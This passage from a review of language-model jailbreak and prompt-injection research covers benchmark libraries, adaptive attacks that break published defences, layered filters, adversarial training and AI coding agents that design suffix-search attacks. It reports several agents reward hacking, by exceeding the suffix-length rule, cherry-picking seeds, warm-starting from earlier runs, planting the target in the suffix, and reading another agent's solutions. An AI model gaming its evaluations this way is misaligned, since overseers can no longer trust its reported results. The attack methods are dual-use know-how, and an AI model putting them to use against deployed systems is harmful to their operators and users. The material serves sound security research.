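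The common test also doesn't give the attacks equal budgets. PAIR, for example, used far more tokens per request than several attacks with similar success rates. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes, with an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request, and rephrasing scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When both attacks could use at most five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and rephrasing scored 16%.

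This changed the number of separate rephrasing searches as well as the number of replies, so the experiment can't distinguish their effects. Each rate also comes from a single run on 50 requests. Still, neither ranking is the correct one, because each applies to a different budget.

The choice of requests can have a similar effect. In JailbreakBench's tests on Vicuna, PAIR and GCG both succeeded on 83% of the requests taken from AdvBench. On requests written for the benchmark itself, GCG succeeded on 80% and PAIR on 58%. These groups are small, since the benchmark contains only 100 requests in total, but a comparison limited to the AdvBench requests would have missed the difference.

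None of these results covers a model released in 2026. The newest model Fang and colleagues tested is GPT-5.1, from 2025. Nguyen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B.

### What open libraries standardise

Several open libraries try to remove these differences by giving researchers shared code. They standardise different parts of the test:

| Library | What it standardises | Main limits |
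|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, attack code, judge and reply length | Doesn't track each attack's cost or test for refusals of harmless requests |
| JailbreakBench | Requests, saved attack prompts, test settings and judge; its leaderboard records the test date and where the model ran | Only 100 harmful requests |
| *AdversariaLLM* | Templates, tokenisation, reply generation and records of cost | Mostly open-weight models, and no direct support for defences added outside the model |
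| Jailbreak Foundry | Attack interface, requests, execution and judge | No white-box attacks, so no GCG, and no image attacks |

The limitations given for HarmBench come from *AdversariaLLM*, which compares libraries on five features that its own new library has and the others mostly lack. The new library would look less strong in a comparison of other features, such as support for commercial models.

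*AdversariaLLM* includes 12 attacks and measures queries, running time and arithmetic operations for each. It records the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies. This matters when comparing GCG, which uses almost all its computation on the search, with Best-of-N, which uses almost all of it on replies. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges and warns the user if a judge's settings differ from those in the paper that introduced it.

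Jailbreak Foundry addresses a different problem, the delay before a new attack appears in any library. Fang and colleagues note that other collections, such as EasyJailbreak and OpenRT, rely on engineers to add each attack by hand. Automating this work has its own risk, because a paper or code repository could contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it. The researchers recommend treating papers and repositories as untrusted input.

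Beyer and colleagues observe that many designers of new attacks still write their own code, because existing libraries are inflexible, unreliable or so complex that they hide errors. Maintaining a library also earns little academic credit. A shared library can spread mistakes as well as corrections. For example, nanoGCG's filter let through suffixes that no user could type, and everyone who built on nanoGCG inherited the problem.

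## Adapting an attack to a defence

The attacks in shared libraries run with the settings from their original papers, so they aren't adapted to later defences. A defence can do well against every attack in a library and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned with knowledge of that defence. For example, perplexity filters stopped most GCG suffixes until attackers added a fluency term to the loss.

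### Why a fixed list of prompts proves little

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that an attacker could afford to run, and let $\text{ASR}(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. An attacker can pick the best attack, so the security of the defence depends on

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(a, D).$$

A test with a fixed list of prompts covers only a small part of $\mathcal{A}$, so its result can't exceed this maximum and may be far below it.

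Suppose an operator collects 100 prompts that got a cooking assistant to recommend wine, and trains the assistant to refuse them. The success rate of those prompts falls from 100% to zero. But if most of them described a waiter, the assistant may have learned only to be careful with prompts about waiters. Nasr and colleagues point out that partial generalisation is still useful in most of machine learning, but not in security. A translation program that handles 95% of sentences is helpful, but if a defence stops 95% of attacks, an attacker will look for the other 5%.

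AgentDojo is a set of tasks for testing prompt injections against AI agents. Its standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but a search that adapted the injection's text to the model succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a useless defence for GPT-5 Mini would therefore have shown an attack success rate of 0% on the fixed test.

### What researchers learned from image classifiers

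Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. But researchers who defended image classifiers often tested against weaker attackers. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

Some of these defences made the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. For example, a defence might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change in brightness then usually has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack can't start. But rounding doesn't prevent a mistake that the classifier makes when a certain pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.7. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and restore it when testing the altered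 image. The attacker can also try different pixel values without using gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, named the problem.

A GCG run can fail against a defended language model because the model is robust, or only because the defence has made the loss a poor guide for the search. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well today than image defences were a decade ago. Most papers reuse old prompts or run a general attack, such as GCG, with little computation and no changes for the defence.

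### How the study of 12 defences worked

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 defences with four kinds of attacker, all of which followed the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers that seemed most likely to succeed.

| Attacker | How it worked | Budget | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Standard GCG | Not stated | RPO |
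| Reinforcement learning | A language model without safety training revised its prompt after each reply, and training updated its weights | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote prompts from a stored pool of earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries | Eight defences against prompt injection |
| People | Over 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes | Not fixed | Defences against prompt injection |

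The researchers adapted existing attacks, rather than inventing a new type, by changing the information available to the attacker and the score it optimised. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper and used a separate scoring function for each defence. Both automated text attackers received feedback on how the defended system reacted, so they could drop approaches it blocked.

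Budget size also mattered. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker's scores were uniformly low until midway through training, then rose quickly after a few partial successes. That defence might have seemed robust in a test with half the budget.

### Prompting defences

Prompting defences add text to the model's input and leave its weights unchanged. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions and ignore any commands inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO defends against jailbreaks rather than injected commands, and uses gradients to find a protective prompt that works against known attacks.

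The table compares the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed injection and the search attack. In each cell, the fixed injection's rate comes first.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

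On three of the four models, the search succeeded almost every time with or without the defence. Both defences are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But an attacker can also write an injection that claims to serve that task, and repeating the user's request doesn't contradict that claim.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their result for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini doesn't quite fit, since the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%, a large difference for a test with 80 cases. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

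The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, and GCG succeeded on 96%. Even in a comparison by Luo and Han that used attacks nobody had adapted to RPO, the defence lowered attack success rates by an average of only 2.2%, and it lowered the quality of the model's ordinary answers by 16.3%.

### Training-based defences

Three of the 12 defences train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in the data it reads, while Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks.

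MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B, so comparing the last two rows of the table shows the effect of its training. The fixed injection's success rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the search's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the search first succeeded rose from 14 to 37.

StruQ's designers tested whether an injection could make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The reinforcement-learning attacker did this in every case. It also succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers. Standard GCG almost always failed against Circuit Breakers in Geisler and colleagues' experiments, so a researcher who had tried only GCG could have concluded that the defence was almost perfect.

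### Filters, and the trouble with gradients

The remaining six defences try to detect attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three commercial or open filters and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. MELON relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

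Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. They argue that gradient steps are hard to turn into real tokens and that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large, unpredictable ways. These are sound reasons for caution, and they fit the poor results of many continuous relaxations. But the study includes only one gradient test, against RPO, in which GCG did almost as well as reinforcement learning. They therefore rank gradient methods low mainly because of earlier experience.

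### People against automated search

The researchers compared human contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The contestants as a group also needed fewer queries.

This comparison is between hundreds of people and one run of the search, and the search's results varied a lot between runs. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The results are strong evidence that a competition finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical expert is better than the search.

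The contestants weren't told which challenges included a defence. They could adapt only by watching what the agent did, so people who knew the design might have done even better. On four of six models, a higher share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% succeeded with it and 29% without. There is no sign that Spotlighting hindered the contestants, but these results don't show that it made the model weaker, because different people may have entered the two challenges.

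### Cost, rate limits and monitoring

Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker can break a defence, and deliberately leave out how much effort that takes. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. An operator may still want to know how much effort an attack takes, because a defence that stops casual attackers has some value.

The prompting defences added almost no queries to a successful search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Other combinations of model and defence took more queries, such as GPT-5 Mini with MELON, at 110. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort against the stronger combinations.

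Rate limits hardly affect searches this short, since 800 queries take just over 13 hours even at one query a minute. They hinder Best-of-N and RAILS much more, because those methods may need thousands of queries or more.

Monitoring could make a larger difference, because every failed attempt is a chance to catch the attacker. Suppose a provider notices 2% of failed attempts and closes the account when it does. The chance of making $n$ failed attempts unnoticed is $0.98^n$, which is 75% for 14 attempts, 22% for 74 and about one in ten million for 800. A defence that only raises the number of queries an attack needs could then be worth having.

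An attacker can make repeated attempts harder to detect by opening several accounts, or by developing the attack on an open model and sending only the finished version. Someone preparing a prompt injection can practise on their own copy of the agent, so the victim's provider may see only one attempt. Luo and Han set budgets of 5 to 80 queries per request, partly to reflect the risk of detection. They also note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Neither they nor Nasr and colleagues measured how much monitoring reduces an attacker's success.

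### Defences in combination

Luo and Han's framework, CASCADE, tests 15 defences separately and together. The defences filter the input, modify it or filter the output. The researchers measured how much each combination lowered the success rates of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and how much it reduced answer quality and increased delay and memory use.

| Combination | Average reduction in success rate | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Added parameters |
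|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 43.1 billion |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 35.1 billion |
| Two small input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 7.1 billion |

The best single defence reduced attack success rates by only 79.9%, so combining defences helped. The largest combination also reduced success rates on two newer models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It wrongly rejected about 8% of harmless prompts chosen because they resembled harmful ones.

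Some attacks seem to be good at getting past both layers. In the four-filter combination, the input filters alone left 17.7% of the original success rate and the output filters alone left 16.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the combination would leave about 2.9%, but it left 5.4%. This is a rough calculation because the figures are averages over several attacks.

CASCADE doesn't include an adaptive attacker, who would look for attacks suited to a particular defence. Luo and Han chose their five attacks by testing them on models without added defences, and they acknowledge that this may miss such attacks. FAR.AI's summary of *STACK* (2025) reports that conventional attacks never succeeded against one set of layered filters, while an attack designed for those layers succeeded 71% of the time.

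Nasr and colleagues also say that their attacks got past combined filters, though they give no separate figures for this. They do report results for filters added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist attacks. Adding PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. However, the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 73% without it.

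The study left out one promising group of defences, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection then can't change the plan, and the attack would have failed in most of the chosen tasks. The finding that most defences fail therefore applies only to attempts to make a model recognise or resist bad text. Agents that plan first can't do jobs where the next step depends on what they read, such as following the instructions in an email.

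### Rebuilding a broken defence

The JBShield defence detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even for a version of GCG that they had adapted to it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that the original paper neither described that adapted attack in detail nor provided code for it. Their own adapted attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and 64.1% after one recalibration of the detector.

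These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no suffix. The 53.4% is a share of the 88 requests, out of 100, for which it did produce one, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100.

Derya and Sunar then built a new detector. It measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of ordinary harmless and harmful requests, and needs no examples of jailbreaks. With a threshold that raises a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary requests, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. When they adapted the attack again to target the new detector, it succeeded on 7% of requests and used 13 times as many iterations.

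This is better evidence than most defences have, because the test gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. But JBShield had also withstood an adapted attack by its own designers before other people broke it. The new test covers one model, and its adapted attacks are all suffix searches with a limit of 600 iterations. A change that strengthens a defence against suffixes can also weaken it against other attacks. The detector recognised only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, while JBShield recognised 77%.

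### Traps for a suffix search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, try to disrupt the search rather than recognise its results. They fine-tune the model so that certain rare tokens seem to lower the token-forcing loss. The search then either gets stuck on a suffix that doesn't work or finds a working one that contains the planted tokens, which the defender can trace. Some attacks stop as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase, so the model also learns to answer trap suffixes with a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal.

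Across five attacks and three models, the success rate for untraceable attacks fell from 53% to 1%. Counting traceable attacks too, the fine-tuned models still produced 124 successful jailbreaks, about 8% of attempts if each attack ran on all 100 requests to each model. Du and colleagues traced 109 of them (87.9%), but 91 of those came from one attack whose suffixes were all traceable. For the other four attacks together, they traced 18 of 33.

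Snare deliberately makes the loss misleading, so, like the image defences that hid their gradients, it may only stop attacks that rely on what it distorts. A good test would include attacks that don't use the loss. Snare cut random search's untraceable success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B from 94% to 5%, but random search still follows the model's output probabilities, even though it doesn't use gradients. Du and colleagues say Snare isn't meant to cover attacks that work through meaning alone.

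Their adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen. An attacker who knew and avoided every planted token succeeded on none of 25 requests, and running the search for up to 4,000 iterations didn't help. However, GCG succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%) in a similar test without the defence. No successes in 25 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Random search succeeded on 94% of requests to the undefended model, and the transfer attack by Yang and colleagues on 89%, so adapting either would have made a more demanding test.

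### Using attacks to train a model

Attacks can also supply training examples. If $q$ is a request, $y$ the reply that the developer wants and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of texts that the attacker may add, adversarial training looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid q, s)\Big].$$

The inner part is an attack, which looks for the text that makes the wanted reply least likely. The outer part trains the model to give that reply anyway. Training alternates between the two:

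1. Run the attack against the current version of the model.
2. Train the model to give the wanted reply to the prompts that the attack found.
3. Run the attack again, because the new weights may have different weaknesses.

Developers often save computation by attacking a model once and training it on the stored prompts. According to Nasr and colleagues, this approach failed for image classifiers, and only training that kept generating new attacks made them meaningfully robust. Generating new attacks with GCG takes a lot of computation for language models, because every round of training needs a new search for each request.

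Even then, the model becomes robust only to the kind of attack in $\mathcal{S}$. R2D2 was trained to resist GCG, but a hand-written prompt still succeeded against it in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests.

### What a credible robustness test includes

Nasr and colleagues draw several lessons for anyone who tests a defence, and the later studies add some practical details. A credible test needs at least the following:

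- **An attacker who knows the defence.** The attack's objective has to take the defence into account, and the paper should describe the adapted attack in enough detail for others to run it.
- **Proof that the attack works without the defence.** It should succeed often on the undefended model with the same budget. Otherwise a low success rate may only reflect a weak attack.
- **Different kinds of attack.** These should include at least one that needs no gradients and one that writes ordinary prose. The defence's designers should also spend time trying to break it by hand, since they know best where it might fail.
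- **Enough computation, with the cost reported.** Success rates at several budgets show whether the attack had stopped improving or simply ran out of queries. Repeated runs show how much depends on luck.
- **A check of the successes.** In the StruQ test, the reinforcement-learning attacker found that it could raise its score by repeating a string many times, which said little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.
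- **The complete system.** If a product has several layers, the attacker should face all of them together. The test should also measure ordinary tasks and wrongly refused requests, because a system that refuses everything has a success rate of zero.
- **Access for other people.** Public code and a simple way to send prompts let outsiders try attacks that the designers didn't think of.

Passing such a test shows that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. This doesn't prove that the defence is secure, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good the attempt was.

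## AI agents that develop attack algorithms

People designed and programmed the search methods in the earlier sections and chose their settings. In *Claudini*, the study behind the comparison of 33 published attacks, AI coding agents did this work. The agents write algorithms that search for suffixes, whereas the attacker model in PAIR writes the attack text itself. Anyone can then run the agents' algorithms on other models without the agents.

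### The research loop

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run programs. The main run used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The procedure is called autoresearch, after a code repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 for automating experiments on training a small language model. Each round has four steps:

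1. **Read.** The agent looks through the code of earlier methods, their results and its own log.
2. **Write.** It designs a new optimiser and saves it as the next numbered version.
3. **Run.** A test program runs the new version with a fixed model, suffix length and compute budget, and reports the token-forcing loss.
4. **Record.** The agent saves its code, notes the main idea and what to try next, and starts again.

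Suppose version 12 often gets stuck at a loss of 2.0. The agent might write version 13 to run several searches in parallel and drop the worst. Optuna, the program that tuned the published attacks, couldn't make this change because it only adjusts the settings that a method already has.

### The main run

The agent had 100 experiments to improve a search on Qwen-2.5-7B. The test was the same as for the published attacks, with ten random target tokens and a 15-token suffix. The best version, number 82, reached an average loss of 0.12 on the targets used during development. Optuna's best result was 1.41, with 100 trials per method.

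On new targets, the losses were 0.27 and 2.24, which correspond to typical probabilities of 76% and 11% for each target token. The agent's loss was lower by a factor of about 12 on the development targets and about 8 on new ones.

The advantage was much smaller on other models. The table compares version 82 with tuned GCG and with the tuned method of Li and colleagues, which had the lowest average loss of any published attack.

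| Model | Version 82 | Li and colleagues, tuned | GCG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.41 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Average | 1.85 | 2.51 | 3.26 |

Version 82's loss was on average about a quarter lower than that of the best tuned attack. On Llama-2 it did worse than even untuned GCG, which had a loss of 4.15. But on Llama-3, which played no part in its development, the new algorithm also did much better than the published attacks, so it isn't just fitted to Qwen.

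The result also depends on the agent. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did as well as Claude, with a loss of 0.24 on new targets. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, only slightly better than the best tuned attack, and GLM-5.1 did worse than that attack, with a loss of 3.64.

### From random tokens to prompt injection

The researchers then tried the agents' algorithms on MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads. They took 50 ordinary requests, each with a document attached, and added an injection and a 20-token suffix to each document. The attack succeeded if the model printed a single chosen word instead of doing the user's task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, and the best tuned baseline in 41.

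A gap of nine cases is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents had never worked on prompt injection or on this model, so the result is good evidence that they had improved the search itself. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the lead over the best baseline fell from 44 to 18 percentage points between versions of the paper. An earlier version of *Claudini* gave 56% for that baseline in its abstract. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Kimi's algorithm succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%.

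The test was also easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers fed the suffix to the model as token IDs, without checking that converting it to text and back would give the same tokens. The suffix also only had to make the model print one word, which is much simpler than making an agent take a particular action.

A later experiment shows how much these differences may matter. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended Kimi's algorithm to try to make models carry out an attacker's tool call, such as sending a payment through another program. They converted every suffix to text before testing it. On MetaSecAlign 70B the attack succeeded in only 6 of 20 cases, although it was given 50 times as much compute as the attack on a smaller model.

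*Claudini* reports a separate test on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies content, in which the agents' best method had a success rate of up to 80%, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### What the agents changed

The agents mostly combined published methods. Claude began with versions of GCG, then merged ADC (Hu and colleagues' search over mixtures of tokens) with LSGM (Li and colleagues' way of rescaling gradients). The table shows some steps from the main run, with the best loss on the development targets.

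| Change | Variants that differ only in settings | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM and momentum | 1 | 4.15 |
| ADC with LSGM | 7 | 0.54 |
| ADC with the losses of parallel searches added instead of averaged | 3 | 9.11 |
| The two ADC versions combined | 46 | 0.12 |
| Random token changes when a search stalls | 21 | 0.37 |
| The same, after returning to the best mixture so far | 5 | 0.90 |
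| ADC with a different rule for narrowing each mixture | 0 | 12.13 |

Even after tuning, ADC alone had a loss of 5.24 on new targets for Qwen, so much of the improvement probably came from adding LSGM. The step from 0.54 to 0.12 was mostly tuning, although it looks like another merger. Summing the losses of $K$ parallel searches instead of averaging them makes the gradient $K$ times as large, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

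Kimi arrived at the same algorithm in an independent run, but with different settings. Claude's version 63 summed the losses of six searches and used a learning rate of 10, which is equivalent to 60 with averaged losses. Kimi averaged the losses of eight searches and used a learning rate of 220. The original ADC used 160.

At least 87 of the 124 versions in Claude's run changed only the settings of an earlier version. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that agents aren't especially good at this kind of tuning. In its test on training a small language model, conventional search programs consistently beat language-model agents at choosing values for a fixed set of settings. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and combining agents with conventional search worked best. If that also holds for attacks, the agents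 in *Claudini* led because they were free to merge methods, and a conventional program might have tuned the merged algorithm better. Running Optuna on the merger of ADC and LSGM would test this.

The researchers regard the mechanisms for escaping local optima as the main source of new ideas. A local optimum is a suffix that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. When a search stalled, Claude's later versions replaced some tokens at random and continued. These versions did well but never beat the combination of existing parts. *Claudini* concludes that the agents produced no fundamentally new algorithm.

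An ablation tested how much the agents depended on earlier human work by restricting which published methods they could start from. With access to the whole library, Opus 4.6 reached its best loss of 0.12. When it could start only from GCG, its best loss was 2.12, worse than the 1.41 reached by tuning the best published attack with Optuna. At least within this budget, the agent didn't make up for the loss of several years of published ideas.

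### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It took up about half of another Claude run in *Claudini*, which produced 189 versions. After about version 95, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the test in several ways:

- **Longer suffixes.** Some versions used more tokens than the rules allowed.
- **Seed search.** The agent tried many random starting points and built the luckiest one into the program.
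- **Warm starts.** Each run began from the best suffix of the previous run, so the final suffix had used many times the compute budget.

The agent also exhaustively tested pairs of token swaps to improve its existing suffixes. The best honest version had a loss of 1.19. Seed search lowered the loss to 0.60, and warm starts lowered it to 0.03.

Seed search works because results vary by chance. Suppose an algorithm's losses over random starts are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of 40 starts will have a loss of about 0.55, even though the algorithm hasn't improved.

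The researchers exposed the problem by running the versions on targets that the agent hadn't used, where the large gains from reward hacking didn't carry over. A seed that happens to work well for one target is no more likely than any other to work well for a new one, and a suffix that already forces one set of tokens does little to help force different ones.

Testing on held-out targets doesn't reveal every shortcut, though. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that a 15-token suffix has room for the whole ten-token target. It started the search from a suffix that contained the target, so the attacked model mainly had to repeat text it had just read. This trick works for any target, and its loss on new ones was 0.04, lower than that of any legitimate method. The researchers recognised the trick by reading the code, excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent not to pursue it.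 On MetaSecAlign, the trick did worse than the best tuned baseline.

In another run, the Codex agent was supposed to start from GCG alone. It found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. A fair test of such agents therefore needs separate machines or accounts as well as new targets.

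Shilov and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by fixing the test cases, random seed, suffix length, compute budget and success test, and by keeping the final test cases from the agent. Even so, a lower loss did not always mean a better attack. Of 50 versions, the one with the lowest loss succeeded in none of six development cases, while one with a somewhat higher loss succeeded in three. They selected the second version because their rule put successes ahead of loss.

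### Other systems

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to design attacks that write ordinary prompts. GPT-5 acted as a "meta-agent" that programmed whole attack systems, each made up of an attacker model, a judge and rules for combining their work. In each generation, it wrote several systems, which the researchers tested on a small set of requests. They kept the most successful one, tested it on more requests and added it to an archive that the meta-agent could read.

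The best systems reached success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B, as measured by HarmBench's classifier. That classifier also guided the search, so the researchers checked the results with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1. The systems averaged 0.58 and 0.59 on the two Llama models, well above AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.12 and 0.23. The attacks had clearly improved, but many of the answers counted as successes were probably incomplete.

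The systems also transferred to commercial models without further tuning. On GPT-5.1 the success rate was 100%, but an existing multi-turn attack had already reached 95.5%, a figure the paper takes from other work. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, AgenticRed's success rate was 60%, lower than that of two existing attacks.

As in *Claudini*, the results depended on the starting material. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two hand-designed systems in the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The search also repeatedly reused familiar ideas. In one run, prompt templates and operations borrowed from genetic algorithms appeared in all ten generations, and refusal suppression appeared in eight.

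*AutoRISE* (2026) has a coding agent edit a single program that generates jailbreaks. Three judges score the results, and the system keeps or reverses each edit based on the combined score. The agent also receives the judges' reasons and separate results for each technique and model, which provide more information than a single loss. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies autoresearch to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and reserves separate cases for the final evaluation.

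All these systems start with working code and a convenient score. Real defences may come with neither, as Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) showed for image classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench*. In their benchmark, an agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce altered images that defeat it. Some of the defences are simplified versions from a course, and the others come from research projects. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the course versions (75% and 79%), but 13% and 30% of the real defences.

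Research code is often badly organised and poorly documented, which may explain some of the gap. Carlini and colleagues couldn't get most of the published defences to run within a few hours. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. But an agent's success at improving a well-organised attack library doesn't show that it can work out how to attack an unfamiliar defence.

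### A minimum test for defences?

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by such agents. This would automate part of the adaptive testing that Nasr and colleagues call for. Designers could have an agent spend days trying to break their defence, instead of running GCG once with its default settings.

*Heads of Security* reports an early trial of this idea. Its defence adds learned gates to a model's attention to limit how strongly untrusted text can influence each part of the model. Shilov and colleagues used an agent run by GPT-5.6 Sol to adapt the attack to this defence over 50 versions. To reach a 50% success rate, the adapted attack needed about three times as much computation as it did on the same model without the defence. With the full computation budget, it found a working suffix in 90% of cases on one benchmark.

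A black-box attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at most 10% of the time against the same defence on the same 100 test cases. A paper that reported only this attack would have made the defence look far stronger. However, Shilov and colleagues include several of *Claudini*'s researchers, so their work isn't an independent replication. No independent replication seems to have appeared so far.

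The agent costs little to run. The *Claudini* runs used ordinary subscriptions costing at most $200, and each run used five processors. A GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment, or 32 hours for 100 experiments. Testing large models takes much more computation. Shilov and colleagues allowed $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations for each case on a 70-billion-parameter model, which would take a processor sustaining $10^{14}$ operations per second about 14 hours. This limited them to 20 cases, on which their defence and MetaSecAlign differed by one success.

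Designers have their own model's weights, so white-box access is less of an obstacle for them than for outsiders testing a commercial system. But the results may be a poor guide to what an attacker who can only send text could do. The 10% result suggests that a defence could fail the white-box test and still stop many black-box attacks.

If an agent breaks a defence, the defence has a real weakness, whatever the origin of the method. Because the agents lack new ideas, however, a failed attack may only mean that the agent didn't have the right method to build on, as happened when it had GCG alone. A report that a defence survived such a test therefore needs to state which methods the agent could read, how many experiments it ran and how much computation each attack had. *Claudini*'s agents worked only on suffix searches, so surviving their attacks would not show that a defence can resist other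 kinds.
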